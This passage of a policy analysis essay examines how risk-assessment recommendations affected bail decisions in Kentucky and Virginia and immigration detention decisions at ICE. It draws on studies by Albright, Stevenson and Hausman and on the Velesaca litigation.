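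The effect of a label is also an odd measure of what a score contributes. People who score 5 and people who score 6 present nearly the same risk, so the 9.9 points mostly reflect how judges react to the label. Cowgill, whom Albright cites, likewise found that crossing from one risk label to another affects criminal proceedings. A fair test of the claim would compare decisions made after hearing a risk level with decisions made without hearing one, which Albright explains the Kentucky data don't allow. Even that test would apply only to Kentucky's cut-off, since one closer to existing practice would presumably have changed fewer decisions.

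### Stevenson's explanation

Megan Stevenson was the first to study the 2011 law, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She reports that many judges had ignored the risk score before 2011, and argues that the law raised release mainly by getting judges to use the information in the score. Albright replies that Stevenson measured the combined effect of several simultaneous changes, including the recommendation, the requirement to consider the risk level and the new policing rules, and that separating them shows the recommendation accounted for most of the effect.

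The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Stevenson's report is about judges and Albright's 80 percent is about cases. Many judges could have ignored the score while most calls went to judges who used it. But if the judges who ignored it handled half of the calls, Albright's lower bound at the cut-off falls to about zero.

The 80 percent matters just as much for the larger estimate of 15 points. By Albright's reasoning, that rise is the effect of the recommendation plus a second amount, which is the share of cases in which judges newly heard a risk level multiplied by the effect of hearing one. If judges newly heard it in 20 percent of cases, hearing it would have to raise release by 75 points to explain the whole rise, which is not believable when the base is 31 percent. Explaining even half the rise would take an effect of 37.5 points. If judges newly heard the level more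 often, a large but possible effect could explain the whole rise. It would have to be 30 points if they newly heard the level in half of cases, and about 19 points if they newly heard it in 80 percent.

Release rates for high-risk defendants provide some evidence against Stevenson's explanation. If many judges were hearing risk levels for the first time, they should have become stricter with defendants rated high-risk, but release rates for those defendants were nearly identical before and after the law. This is only weak evidence, because those rates were already so low that they had little room to fall.

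Albright seems to be right that the recommendation had its own effect, mainly because of the defendants who scored zero. For everyone else, the share of the 15 points it explains is much less certain than the narrow range at the cut-off suggests.

### A short record, and a recommendation with the force of law

If cases arrived at an even rate, only about 13,000 of the 131,000 predated the law, and only about 1,300 of those were high risk. Some scores had very few people in that period, such as 18, which had 22. Albright finds no sign that the two groups were already diverging before June 2011, but a slow divergence would be hard to see in so few months. Those months were also all in spring, so the data don't allow comparing one June with another. These limits don't make a sudden jump of 15 points look like chance, but they weaken the finer calculations, which depend on differences of 2 or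 6 points.

The other difficulty is how to classify the intervention. Albright describes it as an algorithmic recommendation, and a judge did hear it as part of a conversation about a score, but it was also a statute worded as a command. Her explanation for the effect, that the legislature took some of the blame for bad outcomes, depends on the legislature having made the recommendation. The result is therefore better evidence about a statutory presumption with a very light override burden than about advice a software company adds to a screen.

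Kentucky's bail calls are also unusual. Police file charges without review by a prosecutor, so the judge decides before any prosecutor has acted. The judge hears only from a pretrial officer on the call, so the recommendation may have been the only specific outcome anyone proposed. The same recommendation might count for less in a courtroom where a prosecutor asks for detention and a defense lawyer asks for release. Kentucky also bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't afford money bail can't turn to a bond company. A judge there may therefore see money bail as a harsher choice than a judge elsewhere would.

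The study is still a working paper, number 104 in the series of the Opportunity and Inclusive Growth Institute at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. No journal version seems to have appeared by June 2026. The claims have changed slightly between versions. In one abstract, Albright puts the increase for cases near the cut-off at 40 percent, which matches the uncorrected 6.2 points, and attributes it to "reputational cover". The April 2025 version gives 30 to 40 percent. The abstract on the institute's website in June 2026 keeps that range but refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which leaves more room for other explanations. McKay's summary, based on a September 2024 version, gives a 50 percent increase for people just below the cut-off. In the April 2025 paper, 50 percent is the figure for everyone the recommendation covered.

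### Virginia's recommendation matrix

Kentucky's evidence would be stronger if some of its courts had received the recommendation while others used the score alone. Virginia tried something closer to this with the Praxis, a matrix that turns a risk score into a recommendation about release and supervision. *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) reports a trial of the Praxis across 29 pretrial agencies. Comparing agencies over the same months avoids Kentucky's problem of a short period before the change, because anything that affects the whole state affects both groups.

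The trial isolates the effect of the recommendation only if the agencies without the matrix also used the score, which they very probably did. The Virginia score, which weighs eight risk factors and sorts people into five levels, was already a statewide tool. In *A “New Norm” For Pretrial Justice in the Commonwealth of Virginia*, Rose counts 43,324 pretrial investigations and risk assessments in fiscal year 2012, by 31 agencies that served 97 of the state's 134 localities, so few agencies can have been working without the score. However, the totals don't show whether judges in both groups of agencies received the score in the same form or how much attention they paid to it, which is the same gap that causes the problem in Kentucky.

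In Virginia, the recommendation also reached the judge through a pretrial officer, while Kentucky's law addressed the judge directly. The trial report's full title, as given in slides from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, lists officers' recommendations among the things studied, along with judges' decisions and pretrial outcomes. A matrix of this kind can change what an officer recommends, and a judge who trusts that officer may then decide differently without considering the matrix. So even a large effect in Virginia could mean that officers follow a matrix and judges follow officers, which is different from judges deferring to a statutory presumption.

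A trial across agencies also provides less information than one would expect from its number of defendants. Defendants in the same locality share judges, a jail and local habits, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. If a busy court in the matrix group happened to get a more lenient judge during the trial, there could be hundreds of extra releases unrelated to the matrix. A significance test therefore has to treat the trial as a comparison of 29 agencies, and with so few, only a fairly large effect would be distinguishable from the ordinary differences between courts.

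## Why Kentucky's presumption released few more people, and what automatic release did

An order to release someone without money bail shortens their time in jail only if they would not otherwise have paid bail immediately. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* followed about 1.03 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016, from the judge's order to release from jail. Judges' orders changed considerably after the 2011 law, but the number of people released from jail barely changed.

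### From the order to the jail door

Release without money bail rose from 35 to 57 percent for low-risk defendants and from 15 to 31 percent for moderate-risk defendants. It rose by 13 percentage points across all defendants, including high-risk ones, whom the presumption didn't cover. Albright's estimate for covered defendants was similar, at 15 points. But the share of defendants who left jail within three days rose by only 4 points.

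In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, and that it would have risen to 100 percent if judges had always followed the presumption. The law therefore produced about a ninth of the extra releases it called for, or 4 of 37 percentage points.

Overrides explain part of the shortfall, but much of it arose in cases where judges followed the presumption. For every 100 low- or moderate-risk defendants, judges spared roughly 16 to 22 more from money bail, but about 4 more left jail within three days. So perhaps one in four or five of the people whose orders changed got out within three days instead of staying longer. Most of the others would have paid a small sum and gone home anyway.

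*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) looked at people with low risk scores whom Kentucky police had arrested for minor misdemeanors. When judges required money, the amount was usually hundreds of dollars, and 49 percent of those who had to pay left jail within a day. Those who paid got the money back if they came to court and stayed out of trouble.

The three-day measure misses some of the benefit. A Kentucky judge can lower the bail of someone who is still in jail after 24 hours, so some people who couldn't pay at first would have left on the second or third day. If the law got them out after five hours instead, they spent less time in jail, but this didn't change the share released within three days.

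Failures to appear rose by about 3 points. If this figure and the 4-point rise in release cover the same defendants, the newly released could account for the whole increase only if three quarters of them missed court, which is hard to believe. More likely, some people who would have been released anyway became less careful about court dates once they had no money at stake. The law's shift from arrests to citations may also have meant that the people police still arrested were more likely to miss court.

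### How much of the gain lasted

By January 2016, more than half of the 13-point gain in release without money bail had disappeared. The share of defendants who left jail fell sooner, and by 2015 it was lower than before the law. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the original jump. Few things other than the law could have changed judges' orders so abruptly in June 2011. Over four and a half years, though, orders could also have changed because some judges retired or lost elections, or because the police arrested a different mix of people. The switch to the Public Safety Assessment in 2013 also changed who counted as low or moderate risk, and therefore who counted as high risk, so high-risk defendants are hard to use as a comparison group over the whole period.

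The law could also still have been raising the release rate after that rate fell below its old level. Suppose that without the law, the rate would have fallen from 63 percent to 55 percent (an invented figure) by 2015. An actual rate of 59 percent would then be lower than before the law, but 4 points higher than it would have been without it. Stevenson can show that Kentucky did not keep its gain, but the trend alone can't show how much of the loss came from judges returning to old habits.

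Two other facts make her explanation more plausible. From September 2013, some counties began releasing certain low-level defendants automatically. If Stevenson's totals include those releases, judges' own decisions must have reverted more than the totals show. Albright's data show that between mid-2014 and the start of automatic release in each county, judges required money from 33 percent of people with minor misdemeanor charges and low scores. They should have been among the easiest people to release under a presumption that had been law for at least three years.

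### How judges' discretion absorbed the rule

The law let judges depart from the presumption in any case by giving a reason a few words long, and nobody monitored how often they did. The median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to Stevenson and Doleac, and so departed from the presumption for about two thirds of them. (This 37 percent is unrelated to the 37-point rise that full compliance would have produced.) Some judges granted such release to more than 70 percent of these defendants and others to almost none.

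Stevenson and Doleac attribute the judges' behavior to politics, because a lenient mistake can lose a judge more votes than a harsh one. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that also used a risk score. Elections may well explain why Kentucky's judges were cautious on average, but all of those judges face voters, so elections can't easily explain why they differed so much. New Jersey also changed far more of its bail law than Kentucky did, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the way judges are chosen matters.

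Local habit seems to matter at least as much. Before automatic release, some counties required money from nearly all the low-level defendants in Albright's data. Others relied almost entirely on unsecured bail, which lets people leave jail without paying but may require them to pay a set amount if they miss court or commit a crime. "You just get used to how your local judge does it," the deputy director of Kentucky's public defenders told a newspaper that Albright cites. *Disparate Justice*, a Kentucky Center for Economic Policy report on differences between counties, found that nearly 60 percent of cases in the state were still subject to money bail.

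The drift would also fit if the law worked by protecting judges from blame. In 2011 a judge could point to a reform that had just been in the news. A few years later, fewer people would have known about it, and a judge who released someone might have felt more exposed. This is speculation, and judges would have behaved in much the same way if they had obeyed the law at first and then noticed that nobody was checking.

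Another part of the 2011 law had even less effect. It gave eligible defendants who stayed in jail on money bail a credit of $100 a day towards it, so someone with a $500 bail should have been able to leave after five days without paying anything. Stevenson found that the credit reached only about 3 percent of eligible defendants. On paper it was closer to an automatic rule than the presumption was, because it needed no judgment about risk, but it took effect only if someone calculated it, applied it and told the jail.

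### Whose presumption judges set aside

How often judges overrode the presumption varied by county. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that after the 2011 law, judges in some counties changed their decisions much more than judges in others, and that the change tended to be greater in counties with a larger white population. This difference can widen the racial gap across a state even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

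Take two invented counties with 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants each.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without money bail, before | Released without money bail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 90 | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| County B | 50 | 50 | 30% | 35% |
| Both, white defendants | 140 | – | 30% | 51% |
| Both, Black defendants | – | 60 | 30% | 39% |

Neither county has a racial gap within it, before or after. But because the judges in County A responded more, a 12-point racial gap appears when the two counties are combined.

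Albright found that Kentucky's judges were also more likely to override the presumption for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants in the same court. The moderate group spans a wide range of scores, so the Black defendants in it could have had higher scores on average. But in slides on her later work, Albright reports more departures for Black defendants at the same level of algorithmic risk.

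In Stevenson's interpretation, judges read "moderate" as close to low for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Criminal Legal News quotes this interpretation but apparently credits her with Albright's study. Her interpretation fits the pattern, but judges may also have been reacting to facts that the score mostly ignores, such as the seriousness of the current charge. Researchers have to account for such differences before attributing the gap to race, and they can do so only for facts that appear in the court's records.

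The location of the gap affects what a state should do about it. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, describes the disparities as a result of the risk assessment tools and suggests that the state might have to overhaul the algorithm, as well as educate judges. But the disparity in Albright's study arose when judges departed from the recommendation. A better score would not remove it if judges went on making exceptions for some people more than others. (A score can have racial disparities of its own, which is a separate problem.)

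### Taking the decision away from the judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky introduced Administrative Release, which removed judges from some bail decisions. If a pretrial officer found that a case met a list of conditions, the officer released the person on recognizance, meaning the person had no bail to pay either before release or after a missed court date. All other cases still went to a judge by phone.

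To qualify, a case had to meet three conditions, which Albright takes from the state Supreme Court's order of January 2017:

- The arrest was an ordinary one, and not, for example, a rearrest or an arrest on a warrant for missing court.
- Every charge was on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance.
- The person's two Public Safety Assessment scores added up to less than 8, on a scale from 2 to 12.

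Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had served a sentence for an earlier misdemeanor would score 8, just too high to qualify. About three quarters of cases had a low enough score, but only about a third had eligible charges, and 21 percent met all the conditions.

"Automatic" is slightly too strong a word. From December 2016, a pretrial officer who didn't want to release an eligible person could ask the head of Pretrial Services, or a delegate, for permission to have a judge decide instead. This put an override burden on the officer, because releasing the person needed no approval. Albright doesn't count how often officers asked.

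The program started in a few counties in September 2013, spread to about 80 of the state's 120 counties during 2016, and became mandatory everywhere in January 2017. Albright compares eligible with ineligible cases in the same county, from six quarters before the program began there to three quarters after. The main analysis covers 136,917 cases in 99 counties and excludes 21 early counties that had used different eligibility rules. Before the program, release on recognizance followed parallel trends in the two groups, which gives this study a stronger baseline than her study of the presumption, which had 82 days of earlier data.

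Albright finds no sign that police charged people with something more serious to keep them out of the program, that officers altered the scores, or that judges became harsher towards everyone else to compensate. Any of these could have made the program fail. Albright also finds no change in the number of arrests.

### What automatic release did

Before the program, judges released 19.8 percent of eligible people on recognizance, and the program raised this by 50.5 percentage points. In the counties that joined in January 2017, the rate rose from 20 percent to about 90 percent. The measured rate stayed below 100 percent mostly because Albright had to infer eligibility from court records, which don't show, for example, whether a judge had already set a bail amount in an arrest warrant. Those cases still had to go to a judge.

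| Outcome for eligible people | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Left jail within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | about −43% |
| Failure to appear | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| Rearrest before the case ended | 8.4% | +0.7 points (not significant) |

The estimate for rearrest is compatible with a change between a fall of 0.28 percentage points and a rise of 1.68 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out an increase of a fifth over the earlier rate.

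The 43 percent fall in jail time is also hard to convert into hours. Albright measures it on a scale much like a logarithm, on which a cut from 10 hours to 5 counts about as much as a cut from 200 hours to 100. She then applies the percentage to all the hours that eligible people had spent in jail to get 223,000 fewer hours a year. If the program shortened short stays proportionally more than long ones, the true saving would be smaller. Her estimate that each additional missed court appearance came with 26 fewer days in jail across the eligible group would then also be too high.

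Even at face value, 223,000 hours is only 25.5 person-years, so on an average day the program kept about 25 people out of jail across 99 counties, or roughly one person for every four counties. Albright values a day in jail at about $36 and a missed court appearance at $560. At those values, the program saved about $330,000 a year on jail and added about $216,000 in court costs. But a jail with one fewer inmate every fourth day still needs the same building and most of the same staff, so the real savings were probably lower.

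The program still mattered to people who would otherwise have had to pay for release. Albright estimates its effect on them using differences in local habit. The program mainly replaced money bail in counties where judges had mostly required it, and unsecured bail in counties where they had preferred that. The estimates assume that each kind of bail has the same effect everywhere. Of the people spared money bail, 47 percent left jail within a day when they otherwise would not have. About 12 percent missed court and 4.6 percent were rearrested as a result, though the rearrest figure is only weakly significant. So about ten people avoided a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest. Replacing unsecured bail had little effect on missed court dates or rearrests.

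Albright concludes that bail of a few hundred dollars is enough to keep many people in jail. Her evidence is good, but her $360 average for people on money bail is probably too low. The program reduced the average to $83 and the yearly total by $3.2 million, which makes sense only if both averages include people who owed nothing. Since a third of eligible people had to pay, the average for those who did would have been about $1,100. The most common change was from $500 to nothing, so a minority with much larger amounts must have raised the average.

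### Who missed court

The extra missed court dates could have come from people who would otherwise have been in jail, or from people who would have got out anyway but now had no money at stake. Albright separates the two with a simple equation. Comparing eligible people before and after the program, without subtracting the change among ineligible people, failures to appear rose by 5 points. About 47 percent of eligible people would have got out in any case but had their bail conditions removed, and 7.6 percent were newly released. Therefore

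*0.05 = 0.47 × Y + 0.076 × X*

where Y is the rise in missed court dates among the first group and X is the share of the newly released who missed court. If the newly released caused the entire increase, Y is zero and X has to be 66 percent. Using the difference-in-differences estimates for both changes (3.3 points and 6 points) lowers this to 55 percent. Either figure seems far too high, because Albright estimates that only about 20 percent of all the people who got release on recognizance because of the program missed court. Some of the rise must therefore have come from people who would have got out anyway, as seems likely after the 2011 law too.

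That 20 percent is about twice the 10.5 percent rate among people whom judges had released on recognizance before the program. The judges had been fairly good at identifying who was most likely to come to court, but they had also set conditions for many people who would have come anyway. Only 6.5 percent of the people whom the program spared unsecured or money bail missed court because of the change.

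Automatic release also narrowed the gaps between groups that had existed when judges decided. Among eligible people, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 10 percentage points to 2 in how often they had to post money bail, and from 5.6 points to 1.2 in how often they were released before their case ended. The gap in money bail between unemployed and employed people fell from 8.4 points to 0.7. These changes were much smaller across all defendants, because only about a fifth of cases were eligible and white people were slightly more likely to qualify than Black people (21.5 against 19.1 percent). Both charges and risk scores contributed to that difference in eligibility.

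### Why the two can't be compared like for like

The 50.5-point rise under automatic release isn't directly comparable to the 13-point rise under the presumption. About 30 of the 50.5 points came from people moving from unsecured bail to release on recognizance, and unsecured bail already counted as release without money bail under the 2011 law. The closest match to the 13-point rise is the fall in money bail under automatic release.

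| | Presumption (2011) | Automatic release (2013–2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases covered | about 90% | about 21% |
| Fall in money bail | 22 points at low risk, 16 at moderate | 20.6 points |
| Rise in release within three days | 4 points | 6.3 points |
| Rise in failure to appear | about 3 points | 3.3 points |

Automatic release removed a larger share of money bail than the presumption did, although the two reforms look similar by these measures. It removed 63 percent of the money bail in its group. About two thirds of low-risk defendants were on money bail before the presumption, so the 22-point drop removed only a third of it. At moderate risk, the 16-point drop removed less than a fifth.

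Among people spared money bail, the share who left jail sooner as a result may not have differed much between the two policies either. Under automatic release, the use of money bail fell by 20.6 percentage points and release within three days rose by 6.3 points, or about three more people released for every ten fewer given money bail. Under the presumption, the ratio was one in four or five. Release within one day rose more under automatic release, by 13.7 points, which shows that many of the people who benefited would have been out by the third day anyway. Some of that rise came from skipping the phone call to the judge, which could shorten a stay in jail even for someone who would never have had to pay.

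Albright argues that evidence from reforms that judges can override doesn't necessarily apply to more binding ones. As an example, she cites a 2023 study by Ouss and Stevenson, in which a discretionary reform reduced money bail by only 5 points and had little effect on detention or misconduct. Kentucky's results support her argument on judges' decisions, but they don't show what would have happened if the state had made the 2011 presumption binding, because that presumption also covered people with felony charges and longer records. Releasing them automatically might have freed more people per case, since their bail would probably have been higher, but it might also have led to more serious crime.

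Automatic release was binding, but it also covered far fewer people than the presumption. Money bail fell by 20.6 points among the 21 percent of defendants it covered, which is about 4 points across all Kentucky cases, compared with 13 for the presumption at its peak. Release within three days rose by a little over 1 point across all cases, compared with about 4 for the presumption. The presumption was the weaker rule, but it changed more outcomes across the state at first because the legislature had applied it to nearly everyone. It remained in force throughout Albright's comparison, so the effect of automatic release came on top of any effect the presumption still had.

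## How immigration detention changed when the tool stopped recommending release

In June 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people the US government is trying to deport, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk tool could make. Kentucky's 2011 law had done the reverse by adding a release recommendation to a risk score, and release without money bail there rose by about 15 percentage points. Unlike Kentucky's judges, ICE's officers have supervisors who can change their decisions.

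### What the tool scored and who made the decision

The law requires ICE to detain some people whatever their risk, including people with certain convictions and most people with a final deportation order. ICE can detain many others who are waiting for a deportation decision, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without bond. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein quotes a regulation that allows an officer to release someone only if they show they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings. ICE's default was therefore detention even before it had a risk tool.

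ICE began testing the Risk Classification Assessment in July 2012 and had introduced it nationally by the end of January 2013. Its purpose, according to Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, was to reduce detention by basing it on danger and risk of flight. An earlier report, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), describes the steps. An officer interviews the person, and the software combines the answers with criminal and immigration records. If the law requires detention, the tool recommends detention without bond. Otherwise it rates danger to the public and risk of flight separately as low, medium or high. The two ratings together originally led to one of four results:

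- release
- detention with the option of release on bond
- detention without bond
- referral to a supervisor, with no recommendation either way

The officer records whether they agree with the tool and must give reasons if they don't. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the officer's comments before making the final decision. ICE has to make this first decision within 48 hours. Anyone it detains under its discretionary power can ask an immigration judge for bond, but may wait weeks or months for a hearing.

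### How officers' overrides shaped the tool

ICE used 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016, many of them nearly identical (Koulish and Calvo 2019, *The Human Factor*). In January 2014, ICE told its field offices that a new version put more weight on criminal records, partly so that supervisors would override the tool less often. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE also judged the tool by how often supervisors overrode it, which gave the designers a reason to make it recommend whatever supervisors would have done anyway.

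Koulish and Calvo used 1.4 million cases to study how often officers disagreed with the tool.

| Version of the tool | Disagreement when the tool rated danger low | Disagreement when it rated danger high |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

By 2016 officers almost never disputed a high rating, but they still disputed one in five low ratings. Koulish and Calvo attribute about half of this gap to "punitive bias", meaning the part that caseloads and the other factors in their model can't explain. Officers may also have known things about these cases that aren't in the data.

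Changes within a single version are better evidence of bias, because the scoring stayed the same. Under version 6.3, officers' overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on September 26 that year. Officers disagreed with 26 percent of low danger ratings over the 44 days around the announcement, but with 43.5 percent the day after it and 53.1 percent the day after that. The effect was brief, and the exact figures are doubtful because the paper's regression table gives a rate of only 7.4 percent for the same weeks.

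In February 2015 ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond and replaced most of its measures of flight risk, such as family ties and a stable address, with facts such as the date of entry. People who had arrived since the start of 2014 could no longer be rated a low flight risk, and only people with low ratings on both scales could still get a release recommendation.

Two years later, under the new Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans found that in New York, the override rate for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. ICE removed the tool's release recommendation in June. The override rate then dropped quickly because officers no longer had a release recommendation to reject.

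*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) reports that, in the New York office's records, the tool last recommended bond on February 13, 2015 and last recommended release on June 5, 2017. An ICE spokesman confirmed in a statement that the ABA Journal reprinted that the tool could no longer recommend release, but said it could still recommend bond. In New York, it did not recommend bond in any of the 11,185 cases after February 13, 2015.

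### Decisions just before and just after June 5, 2017

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses a regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of the 2017 change, comparing decisions made just before and just after it. Gradual changes, such as ICE arresting more people without criminal records after Trump took office, shouldn't produce a jump on one particular day.

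The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. ICE had also changed the tool so that it referred cases to supervisors two thirds less often, and it recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention for many more people, including some the old version would have recommended releasing. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. If they had been deciding independently of the tool, they would have overridden enough of the new detention recommendations to keep releases near 10 percent.

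In the abstract, Hausman attributes the fall in releases to the loss of the release recommendation, but the cut in referrals may have mattered as much. Referrals must have made up less than 10 percent of cases after the change, and so less than about 30 percent before it. The numbers in this table are invented but fit those limits.

| Result from the tool | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after, at the old rates |
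|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Referral to a supervisor | 27 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Detention | 63 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 100 | 2 |

In this example, the missing release recommendations and the missing referrals each account for four lost releases. The actual release rate after the change was about 5 percent, not the 2 percent in the example, so officers and supervisors would have made up for some of the loss in a case like this.

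ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time as it stopped the tool from recommending release, so Hausman can't separate the effects of the two changes. An officer who sees a higher flight-risk rating than the old version would have given has new information about the person, even if it is misleading. ICE's experience is therefore weaker evidence about what a recommendation does by itself than Kentucky's, where the scoring stayed the same. It is still good evidence that an agency can change its officers' decisions by updating their software. The data also lack demographic details, so Hausman can't show whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

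### Why a supervisor's approval makes release harder

ICE's formal override burden is the same for detention and release. An officer has to give reasons for any disagreement with the tool, and a supervisor reviews every case. But the recommendation determines which decision counts as a disagreement. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain someone with low ratings on both scales usually had to explain why. After the change, the tool no longer recommended release, so officers never had to override a release recommendation to detain someone, but they still had to explain releasing someone against a detention recommendation.

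The need for a supervisor's approval is a second deterrent, because an officer can do the work of justifying a release and then have it refused. Suppose that an officer values getting a person released at 5 and counts the effort of writing the justification as a loss of 2 (both numbers are invented). If supervisors approve 80 percent of such releases, the expected benefit is 4 and the officer writes the justification. If they approve 30 percent, the expected benefit is 1.5 and the officer accepts the detention recommendation.

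Supervisors could overrule a detention as easily as a release, but, like judges, they probably have more to fear from a release that goes wrong than from an unnecessary detention. Giving two people the power to decide can therefore mean in practice that release needs the consent of both, while detention needs that of only one.

After the 2017 change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release, which counteracted the officers' slightly greater willingness to disagree with the tool. Perhaps supervisors no longer felt safe approving releases without a recommendation to cite. But more of the proposed releases now went against a detention recommendation, and supervisors might have refused such releases under the old version too. Counting refusals also understates supervisors' influence, because officers may not propose releases they expect supervisors to refuse.

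Hausman knows of no court where judges almost always follow detention recommendations. In one study he cites, judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. In another, by Stevenson and Doleac, judges overrode 57 percent of recommendations for diversion, an alternative to incarceration, and 27 percent of recommendations against it. He suggests that ICE officers follow detention recommendations so closely because they answer to their supervisors. He compares them to New York police officers, who made fewer street stops once their department required more documentation.

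Independence is probably part of the explanation, but officers and judges differ in other ways. ICE officers work for an agency whose job is deportation, and people who favor strict enforcement may be more likely to apply. The regulation also makes detention their default. Officers can't release people whom the law requires ICE to hold, but mandatory detention doesn't explain most of the pattern. In 2018 the New York office refused release to 1,854 people whom it did not classify as subject to mandatory detention, and it released or set bond for only 46 people in total.

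As another comparison, the people who sued ICE in New York said that immigration judges granted release on bond to about 40 percent of those who got a full bond hearing. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so they are less independent than ordinary judges, but they don't report to ICE. They also hear evidence and argument from a lawyer if the person has one, which could lead to more releases even if they assessed risk exactly as ICE's officers do.

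### What New York's records show

The New York Civil Liberties Union got the New York office's records only after suing ICE for them. In February 2020 it joined the Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, in a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleging that since mid-2017 the office had secretly refused release to almost everyone it arrested. Jose Velesaca, one of the two men who brought the case, was detained for 25 days before he first saw an immigration judge. Nine days later, the judge refused him bond because of his drunk-driving record.

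NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* gives the best-known figure from the case, that release among low-risk people fell from 47 percent to 3 percent after June 2017. The 47 percent includes people for whom ICE set a bond, and the records don't show how many of them could pay it. The 47 percent is also an average over more than four years in which the rate changed a lot. The yearly counts in the declaration by Hausman, then a doctoral student and former ACLU lawyer, can be used to separate the months before the 2017 change from those after it.

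| Period | People with low ratings on both scales | Tool recommended release | ICE released them or set bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 56% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 65% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 24% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 95% | 21% |
| June 6, 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0% | 4% |

In early 2017 the tool still recommended release for nearly everyone in this group, but the office released or set bond for only about a fifth of them, half the rate of the year before. The new software can't have caused that part of the fall in the rate. In the declaration, Hausman wrote that the change in recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions. His later study is more reliable on this point because it measures only the sudden jump in June.

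The records also contradict the claim on the same NYCLU page that the program now recommends detention for everyone. From 2018 to September 2019, the tool referred 206 of the 233 people with low ratings on both scales to a supervisor. ICE detained at least 198 of those 206 (96 percent) without bond. Because the tool had not recommended detention in these cases, a policy or shared habit of detaining everyone would explain the supervisors' decisions better than deference to the tool.

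Bond decisions support the same conclusion. The tool never recommended bond for people with low ratings on both scales, but the office set it in 59 of 482 such cases in 2013 and 2014, and in 1 of 237 over the next two years. Since the tool's advice on bond for this group hadn't changed, something else must have stopped the office from setting it, such as an instruction from managers.

Among everyone the New York office assessed, the share detained without bond rose from 60 to 92 percent in 2015, the largest change, and reached 99 percent by 2018. The tool's scoring changed in the same month that it stopped recommending bond, so the whole 2015 rise can't be attributed to the missing recommendation. The number of cases also fell by half that year, as ICE concentrated on recent arrivals and people with more serious criminal records.

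### The lawsuit and its outcome

ICE told the court that the New York office had no policy of refusing release and reviewed each case individually. A deputy director of the office pointed out that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or a pending criminal charge. This could explain a high overall detention rate, but it doesn't explain well why ICE detained people its own tool had rated low on both danger and flight risk.

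Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on March 31, 2020, which required ICE to consider release or bond in every case where the law allowed it. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that the plaintiffs later returned to court and said an ICE official had admitted the agency had not stopped using the tool as ordered. The two sides settled in 2022. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE continued to deny the allegations.

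Under the settlement, officers have to consider release in every covered case and document their assessment of the person. In March 2025 the plaintiffs complained that ICE was breaking the agreement. They said the New York office had released one person and set bond for none between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*, 2025). These figures imply a total of about 500 people. Most of this period fell before Trump returned to office, so his second administration can't fully explain the rate.

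A federal judge then ordered ICE to comply and to agree with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan for doing so. The order also extends the three-year monitoring period by a day for every day ICE remains out of compliance, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

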